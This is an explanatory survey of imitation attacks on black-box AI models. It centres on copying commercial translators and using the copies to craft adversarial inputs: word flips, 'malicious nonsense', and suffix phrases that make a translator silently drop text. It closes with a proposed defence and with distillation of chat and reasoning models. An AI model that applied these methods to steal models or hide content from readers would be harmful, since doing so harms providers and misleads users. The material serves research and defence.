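# Imitation attacks: copying black-box AI models by training on their outputs

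## What is an imitation attack, and how were commercial translators copied?

An imitation attack copies a machine-learning model by training a new model on its outputs. Many companies offer their models only as a service, in which customers send inputs to the company's servers over the internet and get outputs back. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, never leave the company. But a customer can save the outputs and, with enough of them, train a model that gives nearly the same ones. The original is the *target model* ("victim" or "teacher" in some papers), and the new one is the *imitation model*, or copy ("student" in some papers).

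The attacker has *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, its training data or the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. With a copy, the attacker can avoid paying for further queries or build a rival service. They can also inspect the copy's parameters to help find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or constructed to make a model produce a wrong or harmful output.

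### What an attacker lacks

The training method is standard. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it *distillation* in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and the term now covers any training of one model on another's outputs. In one of their experiments, a large network for recognising handwritten digits made 67 errors on a test set, and a smaller network made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's outputs, it made 74 errors.

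Those outputs were probabilities, and Hinton and his co-authors attributed much of the benefit to that. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to the wrong labels, and "garbage truck" will get a far larger one than "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the large model generalises, which a bare label leaves out.

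An imitation attack is distillation without the permission of the target's owner. It is harder than distilling one's own model. Engineers who do that usually have the model's training data, or something close to it, and can see every probability the model outputs. Krishna and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that an attacker often has neither. The attacker's queries may therefore be quite unlike the target's training data, and the target may answer them badly. With no correct answers to check against, the attacker will train on the bad answers along with the good ones.

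Krishna and Papernot add that distillation is meant to produce a smaller model, while an attacker cares only about accuracy. This distinction is weaker in translation. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 105 papers on distillation in machine translation and found that in almost half of them the distilled model had the same number of parameters as the model it learned from.

The missing probabilities look like a serious handicap for anyone copying a translation system. Such a model typically writes its output one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Word-level distillation trains the student to match that whole list, so it needs the list. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found a way to do without it. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities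 over complete sentences, which means minimising

−Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where s is the source sentence, t runs over every possible translation, and q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to t. Nobody can compute this sum in practice, because the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term. They ran the teacher on each source sentence, took the best translation ŷ that a search turned up, and trained the student to minimise −log p(ŷ | s), just as if a human translator had written ŷ.

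Training on only the teacher's chosen sentence beat word-level distillation in their English-to-German tests and did about as well on Thai to English. It did so even though, in their German-to-English measurements, the chosen sentence accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. A translation service also returns one finished sentence per input, so the attacker loses less than one might expect.

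### Attacks before 2020

Early attacks targeted small models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the public interface. The services returned a confidence value with each label, which is more than strict black-box access would provide. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature and a constant, the confidence p satisfies log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query x gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β, so copying a model with d features takes only about d + 1 queries. An attack on a digit classifier at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy was fully equivalent to the target. Without confidence values, Tramèr and his colleagues could still copy several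 kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, turned to language tasks and showed that the queries did not have to make sense. Both their targets and their copies were built on BERT, a publicly available language model. On a sentiment task where the target scored 93.1%, a copy trained on its answers to random strings of words scored 90.1%. A copy trained with queries drawn from Wikipedia text scored 91.4%, and only 0.1 points less when it had the target's labels without the probabilities. The most expensive attack cost about $500. Copies did much better when they shared the target's starting point. On a question-answering task with random queries, copies that started from BERT scored 79.1 out of 100, while those trained from scratch scored 43.2.

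### The method for translation

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, applied the idea to translation, including systems that companies were selling at the time. They presented the work in November 2020 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect sentences in the source language. No translations of them are necessary, so ordinary text from the web will do.
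2. Send each sentence to the target and save the translation that comes back.
3. Train a translation model on the resulting pairs, as one would on pairs from human translators.

This is Kim and Rush's sentence-based distillation, applied to a target whose owner has not agreed to it.

Wallace and his co-authors judged the copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, normally a human one. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the calculation finds the share of those in the machine's output that also occur in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, times 100, with a penalty if the output is too short.

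One of their examples shows how strict BLEU is. The reference translation was "other places around the country had similar rooms", and the model's output was "other places in the country had similar rooms". Seven of the output's eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. Multiplying those shares gives 1/8, whose fourth root is about 0.595, so a perfectly good translation scores 59.5. (Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, pooling the matches.) A system that scores in the low thirties may therefore still translate decently. Scores also vary between languages and test sets for reasons that have little to do with quality, so they are only useful when compared with other scores on the same test.

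### Tests on targets of their own

Before copying any company's translator, the three researchers trained their own German-to-English models on transcripts of TED talks and copied these targets as if they were black boxes. This let them vary what the attacker knew. The copy could have the target's architecture or a different one. The two architectures were the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an older convolutional design, which combines neighbouring words layer by layer. The attacker could send either the source sentences the target had trained on or sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers used three times as much data in the Europarl tests.

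| Model | Source sentences | BLEU, TED talks | BLEU, news | BLEU against target's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer target** | – | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer copy | same | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer copy | Europarl | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Convolutional copy | same | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional copy | Europarl | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| **Convolutional target** | – | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
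| Transformer copy | same | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

Every copy scored within 0.8 points of its target on the TED talks. On news, which neither the targets nor the copies had trained on, two copies scored slightly higher than their targets. Scores fell only slightly when a copy had a different architecture from its target or was trained on queries unlike the target's training data, although the copy that used Europarl queries needed more data and improved more slowly.

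With the original source sentences, by contrast, a model trained on the target's translations improved faster than the target had when trained on human translations. Wallace and his co-authors attribute this to the machine translations being simpler and so easier to learn from.

The last column is what they call inter-system BLEU. It takes the target's output as the reference and scores the copy against it, so it measures whether the two models choose the same words, whether or not those words are right. Such a number needs a baseline, since any two competent systems will overlap a good deal. Two Transformers trained on identical data but from different random seeds, meaning different random starting points, scored 62.1 against each other. The closest copies scored 69.7. (The paper's running text has 70.5 as the highest figure, but its table has 69.7.)

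So a copy can be closer to its target than a second version of the target, retrained on the same data, would be. This is because the copy trains directly on the target's wording, including its quirks and mistakes, while the two models with different seeds had only human translations in common. This closeness matters to an attacker who wants to study the copy to find inputs that break the original, but not to one who only wants good translations.

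The 69.7 figure should be read with caution, however, because it comes from the conditions in which the attacker has the same sentences the target was trained on, which is essentially ordinary distillation. In the condition nearest to a real attack, with different sentences and a different architecture, the figure is 63.2, barely above the baseline. That is still a strong result, because the two baseline models shared both their training data and their architecture. The copy is about as close to its target as those two models are to each other, but not clearly closer.

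### Google, Bing and Systran

To copy the commercial systems, the researchers sent the English half of WMT14, a public collection of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, to Google, Bing and Systran for translation into German. They then trained one large Transformer on each company's translations. They also checked whether the companies had already trained on this collection, which might have inflated the systems' scores on it. The systems scored about the same on these sentences as on separate test sentences, which suggests that the companies had not.

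| System | Original, news | Copy, news | Original, TED talks | Copy, TED talks | Inter-system BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

On news text, which the researchers associated with their queries, the copies trailed the commercial translators by at most 0.5 points. The gap was as large as 0.9 points on TED talks.

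Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared differences in BLEU with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They estimated that when two systems differ by 0.52 points, people agree with BLEU about which is better roughly 55% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. When different teams had built the two systems, even a two-point difference was no more reliable. A reader would therefore probably struggle to tell Bing from its copy.

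If BLEU cannot reliably detect that one system is better than another, near-equal BLEU scores are also weak evidence that an imitation is as good as the original. The inter-system scores help because they compare the two systems' outputs directly, but the 62.1 baseline does not apply here because it comes from another language direction and another test set.

Individual sentences also provide evidence of copying. Wallace and his co-authors print translations of a sentence about the photon, "an extraordinarily banal boson". Systran translated "boson" as *Sohn* (son), and so did its copy. Bing left "messenger" in English, as did its copy. This is a single example that the researchers picked, but such shared errors are hard to explain if the two systems were just translating well independently.

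The other language pair was Nepali to English. They copied only Google's translator for this pair, since the other services either did not offer it or did it poorly. They queried it with about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and about two million from a web crawl. Google scored 22.1 and the copy scored 22.0, while the best publicly available system at the time scored 15.1.

The Nepali result is in one respect more telling, because it shows that an attack is most useful when the target's owner has data that nobody else has. The English sentences in WMT14 already come with human translations into German, so anyone could have trained a respectable system on them without querying Google. For Nepali, good translated text was scarce, and the copy scored about seven points higher than any system outsiders had built.

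The researchers notified the three companies, and deleted the data and models from the experiments.

### What the data cost

The English text sent for translation into German totaled 640,654,771 characters. Wallace and his co-authors estimated what it would cost an attacker to have it translated in two ways.

One option is to pay for the translations. Google charged $20 per million characters after the first 500,000, so translating about 641 million characters would have cost $12,803. Bing offered a $6,000 monthly subscription for up to a billion characters, so one month would have been enough.

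The other is to scrape the free demonstration page with a program that types in sentences and saves the output. At five seconds per sentence, 4,468,840 sentences take about 6,207 machine-hours. The cheapest cloud machine cost $0.0016 an hour, so the total would be about $10. The job would take one machine more than eight months, but an attacker could finish in under three days with a hundred machines.

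The $10 figure, which people tend to remember, is also the least certain, because it depends on an assumed query time and on the provider not noticing or limiting thousands of hours of automated traffic. Wallace and his co-authors observed that many public demonstration pages had no such limits. These are all 2020 prices, though the price of the official route has probably not changed much. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output for translation by a language model, and equates this with the cost of the standard service.

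The estimates exclude the cost of training the copy. The researchers trained theirs on specialised processors that Google supplied through a research programme, so an attacker without such support would also have to pay for training. Even so, the estimated costs are small compared with the investment in a commercial system, which the researchers put at up to millions of dollars.

### Why translation suited copying

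An attacker can cover translation densely because it is a single task, any ordinary sentence is a valid query, and text in most large languages is free and nearly unlimited. The WMT14 sentences average about 143 characters, so each query returned a couple of dozen words of the target's output, whereas a sentiment classifier would have returned one label. With 4.5 million such answers, most of the words and constructions in a test sentence will have appeared many times in the copy's training data. All three copies fell further behind their targets on TED talks than on news, which fits this explanation, though BLEU can barely resolve the increases.

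Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, later distinguished *local* imitation, which copies a model's behaviour on one task or domain, from *broad* imitation, which aims to copy everything the model can do. The translation attacks were local. A general-purpose language model can write code, recall facts and solve mathematical problems as well as translate, so an attacker who wants to imitate it broadly has to find queries that cover all of these abilities.

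## How was the copy turned against the original, and what defence was proposed?

Wallace and colleagues used their copies to find adversarial examples for Google, Bing and Systran. Even unintended translation errors can do harm. Police arrested one person after Facebook translated an Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them". In 2019 Google's translator drew criticism for turning "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. An attacker would want to find such errors systematically, rather than by accident as the public does.

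Trying edits at random is slow. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the English-to-German copies had a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. A 20-token sentence has about 655,000 possible one-token changes. To narrow the search, the attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the translation gets closer to what the attacker wants, and computes its gradient. The gradient shows how much a small change in each number representing the input would raise or lower the loss.

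Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which the attacker has only for the copy. The attacker therefore runs the search on the copy and sends the resulting inputs to the original. This works only if the two models share weaknesses.

### Choosing which token to change

A translation model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. If the attacker replaces the token at position i, the loss changes by roughly

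(e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L

where eᵢ is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to eᵢ. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Since eᵢ is the same for every possible replacement, the attacker can ignore it and look for the token with the lowest value of

e′ · ∇L

That takes 32,768 small calculations per position, which is far cheaper than running the model 32,768 times.

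The formula treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for changes smaller than swapping one word for another. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the copy with each of the 50 most promising tokens at each position and kept the single replacement that gave the lowest actual loss. They then repeated the process on the altered sentence. They found that checking at least ten tokens per position was critical.

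### Four kinds of attack

In a *targeted flip*, the attacker chooses a word in the translation and a wrong word to replace it. The loss is low when the copy gives the wrong word a high probability in that position. In one example, Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German. When the researchers changed 100 to 102, the translation gave the temperature as 22°C, or about 72°F.

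To create *malicious nonsense*, the attacker starts with a sentence such as "I will kill you" and replaces as many tokens as possible without changing the translation. The result looks like gibberish to an English reader, but the service translates it into a clear and offensive sentence. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" as *Ich werde das Land bombardieren* ("I will bomb the country").

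The other two attacks use a single phrase meant to work on any sentence. The researchers appended seven random tokens to a batch of sentences, then improved the tokens step by step using the average gradient over the batch. An *untargeted universal trigger* changes the translation as much as possible. For Systran, the phrase was the German word *Siehe* ("see") repeated seven times. Added to "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", it produced a garbled German sentence about manuscripts.

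A *universal suffix dropper* is a phrase that makes the translator leave out both the phrase and the text after it. After a sentence about Donald Trump, the researchers added "kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM" and then "the secret code is HX532". Bing translated only the sentence about Trump, so someone reading only the German would not know about the code.

### How often the attacks transferred

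The researchers tested the first two attacks on 200 news sentences. For targeted flips, they picked a random word in the translation that had an antonym in a German lexical database, and tried to make the model output the antonym instead. They barred the attack from inserting the antonym or its synonyms into the input, since that would have been cheating.

| Attack | System | Worked on the copy | Transfer rate to the original |
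|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The transfer rate covers only the attacks that had already worked on the copy. Out of all 200 sentences, the attacks made the original fail on roughly 10% to 19%. An attacker who needs the original to fail on one particular sentence will therefore usually not succeed. But an attacker who will settle for any sentence can find attacks that work on the copy and try them on the service until one succeeds. That takes between four and five attempts on average at a transfer rate of 22%, and about nine at 11%.

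Attacks did not consistently transfer better to systems with more faithful copies. By inter-system BLEU, Systran's copy was the most faithful and Google's the least. Targeted flips transferred best to Systran, but Google was only one point behind. Malicious nonsense transferred best to Google and worst to Systran. Three systems are too few to show whether a copy's faithfulness affects transfer, and some translators may simply be easier to break than others.

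The researchers had to check the universal attacks by hand, so they tried each on one system. They tested the suffix dropper on 100 texts made from ten openings and ten endings, and Bing dropped both the phrase and the ending in 76 of them. For the *Siehe* trigger, the BLEU score between Systran's translations before and after adding the phrase was 5.46, against 62.2 and 58.8 for two sets of seven random tokens, so the damage came from the particular phrase. With only one phrase tested per attack, these results show that such phrases exist, but not how reliably the method finds them.

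To test whether the attacker needed a copy at all, Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary model with the same architecture as the copies but trained on the human translations in WMT14. These attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time. The researchers describe that as about half the rate for the copy, which fits the 17.5% for malicious nonsense better than the 22% for targeted flips. Copying therefore roughly doubled the transfer rate, though the evidence is a single comparison on one company's system.

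### A stricter test of success

There is a problem with counting a flip as a success whenever the antonym appears. The edits may have changed what the input means, in which case some of the change in the translation is correct. In 2022 Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, set a higher bar. They work at MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They counted an attack as successful only if it damaged the translation more than it damaged the input, which they wrote as

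S = 1 + d_tgt − d_src > 1

Here d_tgt is the proportion of quality the translation lost, and d_src is how much the input's wording changed. The researchers measured both by the overlap of short sequences of characters, and adjusted the scores so that a given drop meant about the same in each language.

One of their edits replaced "a" with "most" in "Prince Harry detonated a recently detected mine in Angola". The edited sentence was still 91% similar to the original, so d_src was 0.09. The German translation now meant "Prince Harry last detonated in Angola". Its quality had fallen by 32%, so S was 1 + 0.32 − 0.09 = 1.23.

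The MITRE researchers used eight publicly available models that translate from English into German, Czech or Chinese, instead of training copies of their targets. For each of 1,418 news sentences, they generated up to 1,000 paraphrases and ran them through one model. Without using gradients, they chose the paraphrase that best combined similarity to the original sentence with a different translation. They then tried the chosen paraphrases on the other seven models, which gave 56 pairs of models.

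Every set of paraphrases succeeded against the model that the researchers had used to choose it, but only 2 of 56 attempts to transfer a set to another model succeeded. When the researchers chose paraphrases with the help of human reference translations, which a real attacker would rarely have, 16 of 56 transfers succeeded. Choosing paraphrases against seven models at once and testing them on the eighth worked much better, succeeding in 11 of 16 cases.

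These results damage the 2020 findings less than they appear to. The figure of 2 in 56 counts model pairs, judged over the whole test set, so it can't be compared with the 22% transfer rate for single sentences. Without reference translations, 35% of the individual transferred edits met the stricter standard, but the other edits outweighed them. The eight models also had no special relationship to one another, so the study is more like the 8.8% control than the attacks built on copies. However, the study's criticism of how researchers count successes does apply to targeted flips, and neither team tried the stricter test on attacks built with a copy. The result for seven models also suggests that an attacker might combine several public models instead of making a copy.

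### The record in ATLAS

MITRE also lists the translation attacks in a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). It is modelled on ATT&CK, the organisation's catalogue of conventional hacking methods. As MITRE (2023) explains, ATLAS draws both on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. The case studies carry the label "incident" or "exercise" accordingly. Record AML.CS0005, "Attack on Machine Translation Services", is an exercise, and the actor is Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. It has nine steps:

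1. Search published papers for the datasets and architectures that the targets use.
2. Gather similar datasets.
3. Gather similar architectures.
4. Query the public translation services to collect sentence pairs.
5. Train a copy on the pairs.
6. Violate the owner's intellectual property rights by copying the model.
7. Use the copy to generate adversarial examples.
8. Use the examples against the services.
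9. Damage the company's reputation and its users' trust.

Steps 6 and 9 are harms that an attacker could cause, rather than things that the researchers set out to do. The record also differs from the paper in two places. In step 1, MITRE has the researchers identifying the targets' datasets and architectures, but Wallace and colleagues treated both as unknown. And the record puts the dropped sentences on Google and Systran, while the paper's examples and its figure of 76 in 100 are for Bing. (The researchers did report that all three systems were susceptible to all four kinds of attack.)

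ATLAS now also grades techniques by maturity. According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, this is to help users tell emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS grades training a stand-in model on the target's answers as "demonstrated", one level below "realized".

In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed several ATLAS cases and concluded that many posed little practical risk. They class the translation case as an academic demonstration without malice. They point out that commercial translators cover more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would mean running the attack over 5,000 times, and anyone prepared to do that might as well build their own translator.

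That is a good argument against cloning a whole product. It is weaker for a single valuable language pair, such as Nepali to English, and it barely applies to adversarial examples, which require copying only one pair. A more serious doubt about the adversarial examples is that the attacker has to control the input text, and few people who control it would gain much from a bad translation.

Spammers have a clearer motive, because they write the text that a filter examines. In another ATLAS exercise, from 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security noticed that ProofPoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. As MITRE describes it, they trained a copy on those scores, used it to learn which words the filter scored favourably, and got malicious emails past the original.

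### Sending the copy in the wrong direction

Wallace and colleagues included a proposed defence when they notified the three companies. They deleted their copies but published the code for the attacks.

A provider could always spoil an attacker's training data by returning worse translations, but its customers would suffer just as much. The proposed defence tries to hurt the copy more than the customers. It relies on the fact that two good translations of the same sentence can push a model's parameters in different directions during training. For each sentence, the provider would do the following:

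1. Produce the usual translation y and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard any alternative whose BLEU score against y is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. For y and each remaining alternative, compute the gradient that a copy would follow if it trained on that translation. These gradients, g for y and g̃ for the alternative, are with respect to the copy's parameters rather than its input.
4. Return the alternative whose gradient points furthest from the original's, meaning the one with the lowest value of g · g̃ / (|g| |g̃|), the cosine of the angle between them.

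The provider cannot see the attacker's copy, so it computes the gradients on ten versions of a translation model of its own, saved at different stages of training. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the best angle is smaller than average, it returns y. It returned y for 62% to 73% of sentences, depending on the threshold. The changes to the others could be slight, such as "other sites in the country" instead of "other places in the country".

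The researchers tested the defence on one of their own German-to-English models, not on a commercial system. In one setting, the target's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7, so the target's lead grew from 0.1 points to 1.1. Small BLEU differences predict human judgements poorly, so customers might not notice a lead of that size. The defence also requires the provider to generate 100 extra translations per sentence and compute gradients for them.

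The defence had a larger effect on how closely the copy resembled its target. Inter-system BLEU fell from 69.7 without the defence to 63.9, 57.8 and 53.5 at thresholds of 90, 80 and 70. The last two scores are below the baseline of 62.1 for two models with different random seeds.

The defence made adversarial examples transfer less often. Without it, 38% of malicious nonsense attacks that worked on the copy also worked on the target. With it, the rate fell to 32.5%, 29.5% and 27% at the three thresholds. Some attacks would transfer without any copying, since similar models tend to share weaknesses. As a rough baseline, the researchers trained two models on separate halves of the data, and 11.5% of attacks transferred between them. By this measure, copying added 26.5 points to the transfer rate. The strongest setting removed 11 of those points, or about 40%, and the weakest removed about 20%.

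An attacker who tests candidates on the target would need an average of 3.7 attempts instead of 2.6, so the defence would hinder the attack only slightly. The test also favoured the defence, because the copy had the same architecture and source sentences as the target, and the models that supplied the gradients were Transformers too. A copy with a different architecture might respond differently to the altered translations.

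Some simpler defences would not change the translations. Wallace and colleagues suggest using a language model to spot malicious nonsense inputs, since they are ungrammatical. Raff and colleagues suggest that providers look for odd patterns of use, such as a customer who seems to live in France but queries several models in many language pairs, none of them involving French. This monitoring will also flag some legitimate customers with unusual queries.

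## Does imitation copy a language model's abilities or only its style?

In early 2023, broad imitation seemed to be working. Research groups had cheaply trained chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande and colleagues tested this conclusion by training their own copies of ChatGPT.

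Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The resulting *base model* has learned many facts and skills but often fails to follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. Someone imitating ChatGPT can start from a public base model and fine-tune it on ChatGPT's outputs. The translation copies had no base model to start from, so they learned everything from their targets' outputs.

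### The copies of ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, as base models. ChatGPT's users had already posted so many conversations online that the researchers didn't need to query it for broad imitation. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT and roughly 37,000 answers from other sources, and trained on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens.

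About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions answerable from Wikipedia). Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

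For local imitation, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the benchmark.

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After local imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Local imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT. The model probably didn't learn many of the tested facts this way, since 6,000 short answers can't contain much of Wikipedia. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words. The drop in score after broad imitation may likewise overstate what the copy lost. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

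The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT used a list again in 83% of its own second answers. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the copy's. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Crowd workers without the expertise or time to check would easily miss the errors.

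The copies also learned to refuse questionable requests, as ChatGPT does, and produced less toxic text as a result. An imitator can therefore benefit from much of a company's work on style and safety without paying for it.

### The argument from pretraining

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it to use them. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and imitation data perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference. Imitation might even do harm by encouraging the copy to guess. If the target's answer contains a fact that the base model never learned, training on that answer teaches the copy to state things it hasn't learned.

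On this view, broad imitation would require either an "unwieldy" amount of data or a better base model. The researchers conceded that they had used only simple methods to collect data and only supervised training, in which the copy learns to reproduce given outputs. Later work used more complex data collection and added other kinds of training.

### Copying the working as well as the answer

The largest change came with reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described such a model, R1, and released several smaller ones distilled from it. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning public Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. This was not an attack, since DeepSeek owned R1. But the training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text, so an attacker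 who could see the traces could do the same.

AIME is a difficult American mathematics exam for high school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| R1 copy, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 copy, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
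| R1 copy, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

These gains are in ability, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a confident tone can't raise the score. They are also uneven. The 7B copy scored more than three times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA, which depends more on knowing science. This roughly fits the pretraining argument, since a small model can learn to work through a problem but can't reason its way to facts it never learned.

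Much smaller datasets also worked. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its public interface. They used 1,000 of these traces to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. When the researchers lengthened the copy's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end, its AIME score reached 56.7%. Gemini scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem exam.

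Problems from a 2024 exam might have been in the base model's pretraining data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested its 7B student on the 2025 exam, which took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 model the student started from, and the student scored 53%. It was trained on 1.2 million examples and beat DeepSeek's own 7B copy of R1 by 15.3 points, even though it learned from QwQ-32B, a far smaller model than R1. Better data collection evidently mattered, which Gudibande and colleagues had said was possible.

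### Why traces carry more than answers

The answer to an AIME problem is at most three digits long, so a student model trained on answers alone would have to learn the method without seeing it. A chat answer usually includes some explanation, but not the false starts and checks. A reasoning trace shows how to break up a problem, test a result and abandon an approach that isn't working, and every token of it provides a training signal.

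Training on traces also teaches the student to write more before it answers, which gives it more computation per problem. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o used 711 and solved 24.7%. Extra tokens alone don't explain the difference, because taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

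*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much a student model gains from its teacher's reasoning. The student learned to operate websites from recordings of a stronger model, and completed 41.5% of tasks. When trained on the same recordings with only the teacher's actions left in, it completed 33.6%. When trained with each piece of reasoning cut to 250 characters, it completed 26.8%, perhaps because it learned to break off in mid-thought.

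Training on traces can improve a model even when they reach the wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and separated the right ones from the wrong ones. Models trained only on wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much as models trained on right ones. A 4B model trained this way went from correctly solving about 13% of the problems it had seen wrong answers to, to solving 34.6% of them.

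If the students had mainly been memorising content, that score should have fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that students learn ways of reasoning more than facts. However, their main teacher was a 4B model from the same family as most of the students, so the experiment provides less evidence about copying a much stronger target.

### Do better base models explain the change?

The base models of 2025 were much stronger than LLaMA, so traces might deserve less credit than they get. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, ran tests that help to separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 carefully chosen problems, with solutions from R1, other models and human experts. Its AIME 2024 score went from 16.5% to 57.1%. (Their starting score is lower than the one in *s1* because they averaged over 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one.)

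They then trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and number of parameters but was pretrained on less and poorer mathematical text, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0%, so the base model matters a great deal.

The training data mattered as well as the base model. When Ye and colleagues trained the newer model on 100,000 conventional worked solutions, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Training it instead on about 114,000 examples generated by R1 raised the score to 50.2%. The two datasets also differed in other ways, such as their range of subjects, but the gap is hard to explain without R1's reasoning traces. It seems that the base model must already have the relevant knowledge, and that the traces teach it to use that knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues offer the same explanation for their result with 1,000 examples.

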